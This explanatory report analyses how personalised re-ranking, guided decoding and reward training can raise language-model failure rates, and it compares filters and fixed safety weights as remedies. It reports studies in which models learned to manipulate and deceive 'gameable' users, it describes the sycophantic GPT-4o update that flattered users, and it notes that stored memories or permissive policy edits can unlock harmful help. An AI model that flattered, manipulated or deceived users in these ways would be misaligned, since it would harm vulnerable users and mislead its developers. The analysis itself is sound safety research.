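Re-ranking could make the problem worse in two ways. The simpler one is that the reward model makes a new selection at each turn. Suppose each draft has a 0.1% chance of being a failure. Without re-ranking, the user would see a failure in about 1% of ten-turn conversations. With 40 drafts per turn, a conversation would produce 400 drafts, and the worst reward model, which selects a failure whenever there is one, would raise that figure to about 33%.

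The other is that the base model reads the selected answer before it writes the next set of drafts. Anthropic's reviewers observed that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards around it, sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. If re-ranking selects the most accommodating draft early in a conversation, later drafts will build on it, and more of them may be failures. Re-ranking still can't select anything the base model didn't write, but it can lead the base model into conversations where it writes worse drafts. A failure rate measured without re-ranking would then be too low. To detect this, testers would have to re-rank every turn of the conversation, not only the last.

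### Does the same prompt fail every time?

The filtered re-ranking experiment by Wachi and colleagues gives a rough idea of how consistently the model answers the same prompts unsafely. With one candidate answer per prompt, 9.1% of the answers shown were unsafe, but with 256 candidates, only 1.6% of prompts had no safe answer to choose from. Prompts that always produce unsafe answers can therefore account for at most about 1.6 of the 9.1 percentage points. The remaining unsafe answers, about four fifths of the total, came from prompts for which the same model had also written an answer that the researchers' classifier judged safe.

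This is closer to a minority of prompts failing some of the time than to a few always failing, so selection could make the model either safer or less safe. But the model is from 2024, and some of the variation may come from the classifier, which could label two nearly identical answers differently.

A developer can measure the room for selection without knowing how the failures are spread. Suppose testers draw M drafts for a prompt and find that k of them are failures. The share of all possible pools of n drafts that contain at least one failure is

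1 − C(M − k, n) / C(M, n)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 256 drafts and pools of 40, a single failure gives 15.6% and two failures give 28.9%. Averaging this share over the prompts gives an estimate of the upper limit for the whole set.

Failures that testers haven't seen are hard to rule out. If N independent samples contain no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. To show that a pool of 40 drafts for one particular prompt has less than a 1% chance of containing a failure, a developer would have to show that a single draft fails less than 0.025% of the time, which would take about 12,000 drafts without a failure. The developer could instead generate 40 drafts for each of 300 prompts. If none were failures, the developer could conclude that fewer than about 1% of pools contain one on average over prompts of that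 kind, but the rate for an individual prompt could still be much higher.

Anthropic's test of influence operations, in which a simulated user tries to get help with covert propaganda, already has some of this repetition, with ten conversations for each of 16 scenarios. Even if a model behaved well in all 160 conversations, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.9%. Anthropic reports the share of appropriate conversations. The number of scenarios with at least one failure in their ten conversations would be just as easy to count and a better guide to what re-ranking could find.

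OpenAI reports something similar for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An automated attacker gets n attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If the model's answers were independent and each had the same probability p of being unsafe, it would pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which also determines the upper limit for re-ranking. But OpenAI's attackers change their approach in response to the model's answers, so those answers are not repeated samples for one prompt. A model could do badly on this test and still answer any fixed prompt consistently.

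### Factual errors

Factual errors on hard questions are much more common than clear safety violations. If a model is wrong in 40% of samples on every question and writes four drafts of each answer, the share of wrong answers shown can range from 2.6% to 87%, depending on which drafts the reward model selects.

Real errors cluster on certain questions, which narrows this range. In Slanina's test on exam questions, 41.6% of sampled answers were wrong, and for 10.5% of the questions all eight drafts were wrong. If every question had been equally hard, all eight would have been wrong less than 0.1% of the time. So some questions must have been nearly impossible for the model and others easy. Fitting a beta distribution, a standard curve for rates between 0 and 1, to Slanina's two figures gives a range of about 17% to 68% for four drafts, compared with 3% to 88% if all questions were equally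 hard. The exact values depend on the choice of curve. Even with the clustering, selection can change the error rate far more here than on harmful requests.

On hard questions, the model can also write a draft saying that it doesn't know. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 does this less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when answering from memory, so it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. OpenAI found a similar trade-off when it evaluated older models. Anthropic's Claude models often declined to answer and were frequently wrong when they did answer, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made up more facts when they couldn't search the web.

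Re-ranking can turn this trade-off into extra errors even if the user doesn't prefer false answers. Suppose that, on a hard question, 30% of drafts are correct, 20% are wrong and 50% amount to "I'm not sure". A user who finds "I'm not sure" annoying ranks such answers low, and the reward model learns to do the same but can't distinguish correct drafts from wrong ones. With 40 drafts, there will almost always be a definite answer to select, and the selected answer will be wrong 40% of the time. Re-ranking therefore doubles both the rate of wrong answers, from 20% to 40%, and the rate of correct ones, from 30% to 60%. Whether the user is better off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which is little in a pub quiz but a lot when the question is about the dose of a medicine.

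Published error rates for facts are also hard to use as a value for p. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI tested that model for invented facts on real conversations in which users had flagged errors. These conversations are useful for finding difficult cases, but they contain more errors than ordinary ones.

### Ethical defects and clear safety violations

The rate of ethical defects depends heavily on who is judging. Suppose 0.1% of drafts about the mouldy bathroom advise the tenant to lie to the landlord, and another 4.9% contain nothing false but don't mention that the landlord should be told. For a pool of 40, the upper limit is 3.9% if a lenient judge counts only the first kind, and 87.1% if a strict judge counts both. The two judges could therefore read the same drafts and disagree about whether the base model is a safeguard.

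Judges also disagree about whether a response that gives partial help is safe. Anthropic describes its grading of harmful requests as deliberately conservative. Many of the flagged responses about illegal substances discouraged drug use but contained practical detail, and some readers would call that sensible advice for people who will take drugs anyway. In the influence-operations test, even partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as a failure. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, noticed some decline in the safety scores of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, but suspects that the model is often right and the grading criteria wrong.

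A strict standard is still useful for judging re-ranking. A draft that a lenient judge would accept may be harmless if a user sees that kind only occasionally, but a personalised reward model could select it for the same user every time.

Judges find it easier to agree on the most serious violations, such as working instructions for a weapon, and these also seem to be rarer. In several policy areas, Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 still declined the most harmful practical steps even when it went further into a subject than they would have liked. In the influence-operations test, it helped with ordinary campaign messages but refused to produce the posting schedule and false account histories that would have disguised the accounts as independent voices. If the model refuses such steps in every sample, no reward model can select a response that contains them, and the safeguard argument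 holds for the harms that matter most. The reward model can then affect safety mostly in cases of partial help, where only some of the drafts go slightly too far.

### Does alignment training leave less to choose from?

The discussion of pools so far assumes that the drafts differ. Alignment training can make drafts more alike, which limits how much a reward model can help or harm the user.

In RLHF, developers usually train the language model to get high rewards but penalise it for moving away from the original model. In theory, ideal training would multiply the original probability of each answer y by e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescale the results to add up to one. When β is small, small differences in reward can become large differences in probability.

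In Barreto and colleagues' example of an audience split 51% to 49%, a shared reward model gives the more popular answer a lead of only 0.04 points. Suppose the original language model writes both answers equally often. After training with β = 0.1, it will write the more popular answer 1.5 times as often as the other, and with β = 0.01, 55 times as often. In the second case, the less popular answer makes up only 1.8% of drafts, and about half of all 40-draft pools won't include it. Personalised re-ranking can't give the 49% the answer they want if the base model has nearly stopped writing it. Training in practice only approximates this ideal result, so the calculation shows what may happen, not how far any current model has narrowed.

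A loss of variety also changes how often a prompt fails. Suppose, for illustration, that narrowing squares the odds of failure. Failures then become much rarer on prompts where they were in the minority. A failure rate of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, falls to about 0.01%, and the upper limit on how often a failure is shown, with 40 drafts to choose from, drops from 33.1% to 0.4%. On prompts where most drafts are failures, failures become more common. A rate of 90% rises to 98.8%, and even the best possible reward model then shows failures 61% of the time, up from 1.5%. Narrowing pushes prompts towards never failing or always failing, and the choice of reward model matters less in both cases.

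Slanina's exam results are consistent with this. The model was about seven points more accurate when it built its answer from the most probable words, which removes all variety, than when it sampled at random. So its more probable answers were, on average, correct more often.

A developer who makes sampling more random to get more varied drafts for personalisation faces the same trade-off. If the change takes the square root of the odds instead of squaring them, a failure rate of 0.01% becomes 1%, and the limit for 40 drafts rises from 0.4% to about a third. Real sampling settings act on one word at a time, so the change would be less regular. Developers can avoid some of the risk by keeping randomness low and varying the instructions instead, such as asking the base model for one brief draft, one detailed draft and one friendly draft. They would still need to measure the failure rate for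 each instruction, because a request for brevity may make the model leave out the warning about ammonia.

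## Does the limit hold when the reward model trains or steers the language model?

Re-ranking can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was, because it only chooses among n finished drafts. Developers can also apply a personalised reward while the language model is still writing, or train the language model on it. Both change what the model writes, and the n-fold limit doesn't apply to either.

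### Steering each word

A language model builds an answer out of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Guided decoding adjusts those probabilities as the model writes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, propose a personalised version. At each step, their method takes the base model's ten most probable next tokens and gives each one the score

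log(base model's probability) + s × (personalised reward for the token)

where s is the strength of the steering. The method adds the highest-scoring token to the answer and repeats the process. The reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the reward-feature model, but it is meant to account for what a token leads to later in the answer.

Suppose the base model has just explained how to clean mould with bleach. The model gives a 98% probability to a token that begins the warning about ammonia, and 1% to the token that ends the answer. If 1% of drafts therefore lack the warning, re-ranking 40 drafts could select one without it at most 33% of the time. Guided decoding at s = 1 will end the answer without the warning every time if the reward for ending is more than ln(98), or 4.6 points, higher than the reward for continuing.

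The effect also multiplies over the length of an answer. If steering doubles the probability of each of 20 tokens in a row, the passage they form becomes about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. Re-ranking would need at least a million drafts to achieve that.

The base model still provides some protection, because the method can never pick a token outside the base model's top ten. But when the base model gives one token nearly all the probability, some of the other nine may have probabilities of one in several thousand, and the method can still pick them. The base model then continues from that token, so a few steered words at the start of an answer, such as an agreement in place of a refusal, could lead it to write text it would otherwise rarely write.

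In Chen and colleagues' tests, stronger steering raised the reward scores up to a point, beyond which the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness fell. They suggest that strong steering pulls the text too far from the base model's core knowledge. At the strength they chose, GPT-4 judged the answers steered towards harmlessness to be more harmless in 92% to 100% of comparisons across four base models. The simulated users wanted answers that were harmless, helpful or funny, or that differed in such things as expertise and detail, so these results don't show what guided decoding would do for a user who dislikes caution.

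Chen and colleagues also used the same reward to pick the best of ten complete answers. On some of their measures, this did better than guided decoding, which steers each token, though its results varied more between runs. So a developer may be able to keep the n-fold limit without giving up much personalisation. Guided decoding is attractive mainly because it needs less computation. It took two to three times as long as ordinary generation, while best-of-ten requires the base model to write ten answers.

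### A case where steering helped

A developer can make guided decoding safer by restricting what the reward can favour. In *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding*, another bachelor thesis from Delft, Coroi (2026) steers an aligned model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, away from the types of toxic language that a particular user dislikes. Coroi calculates the user's weight for each type from their PRISM ratings, with the formula that Slanina used for re-ranking. At each step, the Detoxify classifier scores the 20 most probable next tokens for six types of toxicity. The simplest version of the method multiplies each score by the user's weight for that type, adds up the results, and subtracts a multiple of the total from the token's log probability.

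The weights and scores are never negative, so the method can only penalise tokens. No user's profile can make it favour toxic language, at least as Detoxify measures it. The penalties can be very large, though, because Coroi multiplies the total by 30,000. For a user with a weight of 0.02, raising a token's toxicity score by 0.01 divides its odds relative to an unpenalised token by about 400.

Coroi tested three versions, each on three samples of 200 PRISM prompts. The error was the average difference in toxicity score between the new answer and the answer the same user had accepted.

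| Version | Reduction in error | Correct answers on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 66.1% |
| Steering for every user | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| No steering for the most tolerant users | 19.2% | 65.4% |
| Penalty only above the user's usual level of toxicity | 14.8% | 65.7% |

Steering for every user reduced the error by 7% in one sample and 31% in another. Much of this improvement was common to all users, since even another person's weights predicted most of the pattern of reductions. On a scale where 1 means the reductions were exactly proportional to the weights, the median was 0.845 with the user's own weights and 0.765 with somebody else's. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

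Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. Guided decoding has an advantage here because it doesn't need varied drafts, so it avoids the random sampling that lowered the score by about seven points in Slanina's re-ranking test. However, Coroi asked the model to reply with a single letter. A toxicity classifier is unlikely to score A much differently from C, so this test couldn't show whether steering distorts longer answers.

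One of Coroi's examples suggests that steering can leave relevant information out of an answer. A user who was sensitive to attacks on identity asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion. The unsteered answer mentioned conquests, and groups that have misinterpreted Islamic teachings to justify terrorism. The steered answer said that many people see Islam as a peaceful religion and described its teachings on peace and forgiveness. The user may well prefer the steered answer, but it omits part of the history. Coroi found lower toxicity scores but had no human judges, so the results don't show whether users were better served.

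### Training with a penalty for change

When developers train the language model on the reward, the penalty for moving away from the original model sets a separate limit, which doesn't depend on the number of drafts. In the earlier formula for ideal training, a reward of r contributes a factor of e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. So if the rewards for a prompt span R points, no answer can become more than e^(R/β) times as likely as under the original model.

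The table shows the formula's values for a reward model that scores every failure two points above every sound answer. The last row gives the result of re-ranking with the same reward model.

| Use of the reward | Failure rate, if originally 0.01% | Failure rate, if originally 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Training, β = 1 | 0.07% | 6.9% |
| Training, β = 0.5 | 0.5% | 35.5% |
| Training, β = 0.2 | 68.8% | 99.6% |
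| Training, β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Re-ranking 40 drafts | 0.4% | 33.1% |

Training does less damage than re-ranking 40 drafts when the penalty is strong, but with a weak penalty it can turn a failure that the base model wrote once in 10,000 samples into the trained model's usual answer.

Actual training only approximates this ideal. The language model writes some answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training can't reward a failure that never appears in those answers, so the model's existing safety training may protect it for a while.

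### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users, including some "gameable" users who liked harmful answers. The models learned to target the gameable users with manipulative or deceptive answers, even when there were few such users.

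Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) extended this work in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* to find out which models are most at risk. They trained 11 aligned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three settings, and half of the users in each setting were gameable.

| Setting | What the user brings | How the model can recognise a gameable user | Correlation between model size and harm |
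|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | An ongoing problem, such as drug use, for a chatbot in the role of therapist | The model's instructions describe the user as insecure and easily persuaded | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | A harmful step the user hasn't taken before, such as starting to smoke | The message asks for approval in its tone | +0.81 |
| Political Question-Answer | A question about politics | The message sounds set in its views | +0.72 |

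For each prompt, the model wrote five answers. A reward judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read the conversation and a description of what the user wanted, such as a reason to justify drinking, and predicted how satisfied that user would be. The judge is in effect a personalised reward model based on a written description instead of ranked pairs. Training then made the higher-scoring answers more likely. A different model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how harmful the answers were, and the researchers recorded the largest gap in harmfulness between gameable and other users during training.

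Larger models became less harmful to gameable users than smaller ones did in Therapy Talk, but more harmful in the other two settings. To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist removed the link between size and harm. The link became clearly negative, as in Therapy Talk, only after they also described the users' vulnerability in the instructions and removed the differences in tone between gameable and other users. Their explanation is that larger models respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but are also better at noticing that a user wants approval and at giving it.

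Prior safety training did help in Therapy Talk. Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the training with two seven-billion-parameter models without alignment training, and both became about as harmful as the smallest aligned models. The aligned versions of both models showed little or no such harm. This comparison rules out size alone as the explanation, but it can't fully separate the effect of safety training from that of learning to follow instructions, since alignment training teaches both.

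The most troubling result for the safeguard argument is that the models' answers before training didn't reliably predict how safe they would be afterwards. In Therapy Talk, Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no gap between the two kinds of user. After training, the 4-billion model had a larger gap than the two smaller models in its family, while the 7- and 14-billion models stayed much safer. Scores on most public safety tests, including resistance to jailbreaks, didn't predict the outcome either, though a sycophancy test predicted harm well in Action Advice. A developer who re-ranks drafts can work out the worst case from the base model's failure rate, but one who trains on the reward can't, because models that look equally safe before training may differ widely in safety afterwards.

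The size of the training run may explain part of this. Each run used about 300 prompts from gameable users, with five answers to each, or about 1,500 in total. If a model gives harmful advice in 0.01% of answers, there is a 14% chance that at least one such answer appears and can be rewarded. At 0.1%, the chance is 78%. A tester who reads 100 answers before training would probably see no harmful advice in either case. The training settings listed by Eshuijs and colleagues include no penalty for moving away from the original model, so little would stop the model from giving more harmful advice once it had begun.

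Eshuijs and colleagues call this protection a "safety buffer" and argue that it depends on training a model only on its own current answers to each prompt. Williams and colleagues instead collected 160 conversations at a time and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a rare harmful answer that scored well was more likely to be used in training. This could plausibly explain the different results, but Eshuijs and colleagues didn't test it, because they trained only with their own method.

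Safe answers could also earn a high reward. In Therapy Talk, an answer's harmfulness explained only 5% of the variation in its reward from gameable users, compared with 65% in the political setting. Asking the user questions raised the reward in both advice settings, while cautious phrases and advice to see a professional lowered it. So a model could please these users by showing interest in them, without encouraging the habit. It is uncertain whether real people would reward the same things, since a language model played every user and a second language model's scores often differed from the first's. The models tested are also small by current standards.

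### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained an update to ChatGPT on real users' ratings and had to withdraw it within days. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, was a new version of GPT-4o, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced the withdrawal and attributed the behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation on 2 May.

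OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of rewards for such things as correctness, safety and user approval. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings can favour more agreeable answers.

Such a mixture can be sensitive to the weight given to user ratings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer one point higher than a flattering one, while the user ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If the ratings make up 30% of the mixture, the honest answer scores 0.25 points higher overall. If they make up 50%, the flattering answer scores 0.25 points higher. If a model originally wrote both equally often, then after ideal training with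 β = 0.1 it would write the honest answer about 12 times as often as the flattering one in the first case, and the reverse in the second.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

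This reward was pooled over all users and used in training, so the episode is only an analogy for personalised re-ranking. OpenAI also describes its explanation as an early assessment of several combined changes, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Users' approval was among OpenAI's reasons for releasing the update, and a personalised reward model that learned to flatter would win approval too. But re-ranking would leave the language model unchanged, so a developer could undo the harm by switching it off.

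OpenAI responded in part by promising more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities, because one default can't suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

### When selected answers become training data

A developer who re-ranks answers will accumulate a large collection of answers that suited somebody, and may want to train the next version of the language model on them. If the training worked perfectly, the new model's first draft would be as good, or as bad, as the best of n drafts from the old one. Re-ranking n drafts from the new model would then be equivalent to re-ranking n² drafts from the old one, and after k rounds the equivalent pool would be n^k. The upper limit on failures becomes

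1 − (1 − p)^(n^k)

where p is the original failure rate. With 40 drafts and a failure rate of 0.01%, the limit is 0.4% after one round, 14.8% after two and 99.8% after three.

That is again the worst case. In the earlier Gumbel example, a lean of two points towards failures gave a failure rate of at most 6.9%. Repeated rounds can't exceed that figure if the scores never change, but a developer would probably refit the reward model on each new set of answers. If each refit produced new random errors but kept the same lean, the failure rate with large pools would rise from 1% to 6.9%, then 35.5%, then 80.3%.

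Under re-ranking, one person's dislike of warnings affects only the answers that person sees. But if the developer trains a shared model on all users' selected answers, that dislike makes warnings slightly rarer in everyone's drafts.

Training can also change how a model behaves on subjects that the selected answers never touched. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three aligned models on collections of harmless answers about medicine, programming, science and Singaporean culture. They measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to 5,000 harmful questions. Llama-3 gave unsafe answers 4.4% of the time before the extra training and 15.3% after training on the medical answers. Training it instead on the same medical answers in a clear, itemised layout gave a rate of 4.5%.

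Remarks such as "as an AI", which appeared in many of the answers about Singapore, also affected safety. In a version of that collection with a different layout, Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the harmful questions when those remarks were present and to 39.3% when they were absent. The effect was much smaller for Qwen2, whose rate rose from 4.3% to 5.8%.

Personalised reward models learn preferences about things like layout and stock phrases. If a user dislikes lists or the phrase "as an AI", re-ranking can satisfy that taste harmlessly, but training on the answers the user preferred might make the model less safe on questions the user never asked. This remains a conjecture, because Li and colleagues didn't use a reward model to choose their training answers. But when they scored the answers with five public reward models, the itemised versions that kept models safer often scored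 lower than the originals, so these reward models would not reliably have chosen the safer training data.

### Personalisation without a reward model

Many assistants personalise their answers by storing facts about the user and adding the relevant ones to the prompt. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* that this can make a language model less safe even when every stored fact is true and innocent. In one example, an assistant with no stored facts about the user refuses a dangerous request about fire. When it has stored memories of the user's hiking trips, it treats the request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

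Guo and colleagues' test, PS-Bench, gives a language model the same harmful requests with and without memories from a user's past conversations. They combined five language models with five memory systems and retrieved three memories per request. An automatic judge counted the requests for which the model gave usable help.

| Language model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no memories | With memories (range over five systems) |
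|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Memories raised the success rate of harmful requests in all 25 combinations, with relative increases of 16% to 244%. The largest increase was for DeepSeek-V3.2, where harmful requests became 3.4 times as likely to succeed. Truthful memories, without any selection among drafts, therefore had nearly as large an effect in this case as re-ranking four drafts, which could multiply the rate by at most four.

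When Guo and colleagues added memories of conversations on a single theme, such as money worries, the success rate rose mainly for harmful requests on a related subject. They also found that adding memories moved Qwen3-8B's internal representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones. Both findings fit their explanation that memories give the model an innocent reason for the request.

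In a further test with GPT-4o-mini, the assistant first identified memories that might justify an unsafe request, then reminded the model not to use them that way. With one of the memory systems, this cut the success rate from 28.7% to 19.6%. That is lower than the 23.1% without any memories, so the reminder probably both corrected for the memories and made the model more cautious in general.

PS-Bench is a limited guide to current assistants because its conversations were partly synthetic, each harmful request was a single message, and newer language models may be harder to mislead. Still, it adds to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' evidence that personalising the prompt changes what the base model writes, and therefore its failure rate before re-ranking. If GPT-4o failed equally often on every harmful request, the upper limit for a pool of four drafts would be 47% without memories and 75%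 with the memory system that raised its failure rate the most. A developer who adds re-ranking to an assistant with memory therefore needs to measure the base model's failure rate with the memories in place.

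## What can keep personalised re-ranking from selecting bad answers?

A developer who can't lower the base model's failure rate further can still change how the system chooses among drafts. Suppose Ben, who likes short, friendly answers, asks about his mouldy bathroom, and the base model writes four new drafts. The scores in this example are invented.

| Draft | Ben's personal score | Safety | Factuality | Shared reward |
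|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous:** two chatty lines that recommend mixing bleach with an ammonia cleaner | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.70 | −1.5 |
| **False:** two chatty lines claiming that mould grows only on dirt, so airing the room is pointless | 1.6 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| **Short and sound:** wash, dry, air the room, never mix bleach with ammonia | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| **Long and sound:** the same advice in numbered steps | −1.0 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.6 |

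The safety and factuality scores are a checking model's estimates of how likely a draft is to be safe and how likely it is to be true. The shared reward comes from a non-personalised reward model. If the system ranks by personal score alone, Ben gets the dangerous draft.

### Removing bad drafts first

The developer can discard every draft that scores below 0.5 on either check. Only the two sound drafts remain, and Ben gets the short one.

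How well this works in general depends on m, the share of failures that the filter misses. A draft enters the ranking as a failure only if the base model writes a failure and the filter misses it, which happens with probability m × p. For n independent drafts, the upper limit becomes

P(the user sees a failure) ≤ 1 − (1 − m·p)^n ≤ n·m·p

When n·m·p is small, the last two values are almost equal. For example, with p = 1% and n = 40, a filter that misses one failure in ten (m = 10%) lowers the limit from 33.1% to 3.9%, and n·m·p is 4%. The simpler bound, n·m·p, holds even if the drafts are not independent, because it is the average number of missed failures in a pool, and the chance of at least one can't exceed that average.

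A filter with a low average miss rate can still miss every bad answer on one subject. A filter that misses 10% of bad answers might catch nine in ten on every subject, or it might catch everything except bad advice about household chemicals, in which case it doesn't protect Ben. If the checker gives the dangerous draft a safety score of 0.95, the draft passes and Ben sees it, because only his preferences determine the ranking after the filter.

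Filters also reject good drafts. A filter that flags the words "toxic gas" might discard drafts that warn about the mixture and keep those that don't.

If no draft passes, the developer can have the base model write more drafts or show a refusal. Sampling until a draft passes is risky. If 90% of the drafts for a prompt are failures, and the filter misses a tenth of them but never rejects a sound draft, the first draft to pass will be a failure 47% of the time. Stopping after a fixed number of drafts and refusing is safer, although an overcautious filter will then cause refusals of harmless questions.

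### Safety features with fixed weights

Barreto and colleagues note that it should be easy to add features to their model for agreed measures such as safety, helpfulness and factuality. The developer would also have to keep the weights on these features fixed, because otherwise fitting the model to a new user's choices could make them negative.

Suppose the total score is the personal score plus 4 times the safety score plus 4 times the factuality score. The short, sound draft then gets 8.8, the long one 6.7, the false one 5.6 and the dangerous one 5.0. If the checker wrongly gives the dangerous draft 0.95 for safety, its total rises to 8.6. Ben still gets the short, sound draft, but only because the dangerous one also lost points for factuality. If the base model hadn't written that sound draft, he would have got the dangerous one.

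With fixed weights alone, the system always picks a draft, even when all of them are bad. If the base model had written only the two bad drafts, Ben would get the false one. A developer who wants the system to refuse in such cases also has to set a minimum score.

The fixed weights can also fail if the personal score grows too large. A user ranks so few pairs that some set of personal weights usually predicts every choice. Doubling those weights makes the same predictions more confident, so logistic regression keeps increasing them unless the developer limits their size. If Ben's personal scores were ten times as large, the dangerous draft would outscore the short, sound one by 23.0 to 19.6.

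The remedy is to limit the range of the personal scores. If the fixed safety weight is a and the personal scores differ by at most B, a draft can't outrank an equally accurate one whose safety score is more than B/a higher. In Ben's case, a is 4 and B is 3, so the safer of two equally accurate drafts always ranks higher if their safety scores differ by more than 0.75.

### Smaller pools and mixed rewards

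A developer can also limit the number of drafts, which requires no checker. If each draft fails with probability p, a pool of about t/p drafts keeps the upper limit on failures within a target t. If the drafts first go through a filter that misses a fraction m of failures, the pool can contain about t/(m·p). With a failure rate of 0.1% and a target of 1%, that allows 10 drafts without a filter and 100 with one that misses a tenth of failures.

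A small pool helps little when failures are common. If the system ranked two of Ben's four drafts, chosen at random, he would get a bad one five times out of six, compared with half the time if it showed him a single random draft. Smaller pools also contain less variety, which limits personalisation.

Another option is to mix the personal reward with the shared one:

score = (1 − λ) × personal reward + λ × shared reward

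With λ below 0.19, Ben gets the dangerous draft. Between 0.19 and 0.33 he gets the false one, and between 0.33 and 0.79 he gets the short, sound one. Above 0.79 he gets the long draft, which the shared reward model would pick for any user. The useful range is wide here but will differ between users and prompts. Mixing also passes on the shared model's mistakes. If that model scored the dangerous draft 1.0, the same as the short, sound one, an equal mixture would select the dangerous draft.

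| Remedy | Scores as in the table | Scorer sees no danger in the mixture | Only the two bad drafts available |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Filter | Short and sound | Dangerous | None passes |
| Fixed weights of 4 | Short and sound | Short and sound | False |
| Equal mixture with the shared reward | Short and sound | Dangerous | False |
| Random two of the drafts | Bad in 5 of 6 cases | Bad in 5 of 6 cases | Dangerous |

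Fixed weights do best in the middle column only because a second check lowered the dangerous draft's score. The remedies fail under different conditions, so combining them makes sense. A developer could filter out clear violations, rank the remaining drafts with fixed weights, and keep the pool of drafts small to limit the damage from bad ones the filter misses.

### Written rules in the score

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried a form of fixed weights in training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, they split a safety policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The total reward was an ordinary reward model's score plus a weighted sum of those probabilities, the same form as a reward-feature model with added safety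 features.

In a human evaluation, 93.6% of answers from a model trained only for helpfulness contained nothing the policy prohibited. Adding the rules raised this to 97.3%, and the share of harmless requests the model answered fell only from 98.1% to 97.0%. With training on human safety labels instead, no answers contained prohibited content, but the model answered only 84.7% of harmless requests.

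The quality of the grader matters for personalisation. The smallest model judged the statements correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%, and weaker graders led to more needless refusals. The weights matter too, because Mu and colleagues fitted them to one reward model, so that good answers would get higher total scores than bad ones. Weights large enough for that model may be too small for a user whose personal reward strongly favours a bad answer. A developer would have to fit them against many users' rewards, or limit the range of the personal score.

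Changing the policy in this method requires rewriting the statements and refitting the weights. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) instead trained a reward model that takes the policy as input along with the conversation. The policy is a list of categories, each with a plain-language guideline about what is allowed. The model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, outputs a label of safe or unsafe and a score from 0 to 1.

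To teach the model to follow the written policy, the researchers varied the policy while keeping the answers the same. For each conversation, another language model invented one category that would make the answer unsafe and one that would not. The researchers added these categories to the policy at random, removed others, and relabelled the answer to match the new policy.

The researchers taught the reward model strictness in a similar way. A language model divided each category into kinds of violation, ranked them by severity, and wrote guidelines that prohibited only the worst kind, the worst two kinds, and so on. The researchers kept a pair of guidelines only if they could be confident that the stricter one flagged more than 95% of what the more lenient one did. They trained the reward model to give an answer a lower safety score under the stricter guideline. In a manual check of 100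 such pairs, 85% had the intended order.

On CoSApien, a test with unfamiliar policies, the model's F1 score was 94.6%, against 86.9% for the best existing model in the comparison. (F1 combines the share of violations a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.) On DynaBench, a harder test, the lead was smaller, 75.8% to 73.4%. The scores the model assigned on CoSApien were also closer to true probabilities than the other models' scores, which helps developers choose a threshold for a filter.

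The model doesn't follow its written policy completely. With a strict policy, it flagged 84% of answers that violated a given category. It still flagged 72% after the category was deleted, but only 14% after the category was replaced with a rule that explicitly allowed the content. Anyone who can write a permissive rule can therefore remove most of the model's caution. If users could edit the policy, it would no longer keep re-ranking from selecting bad answers that they prefer.

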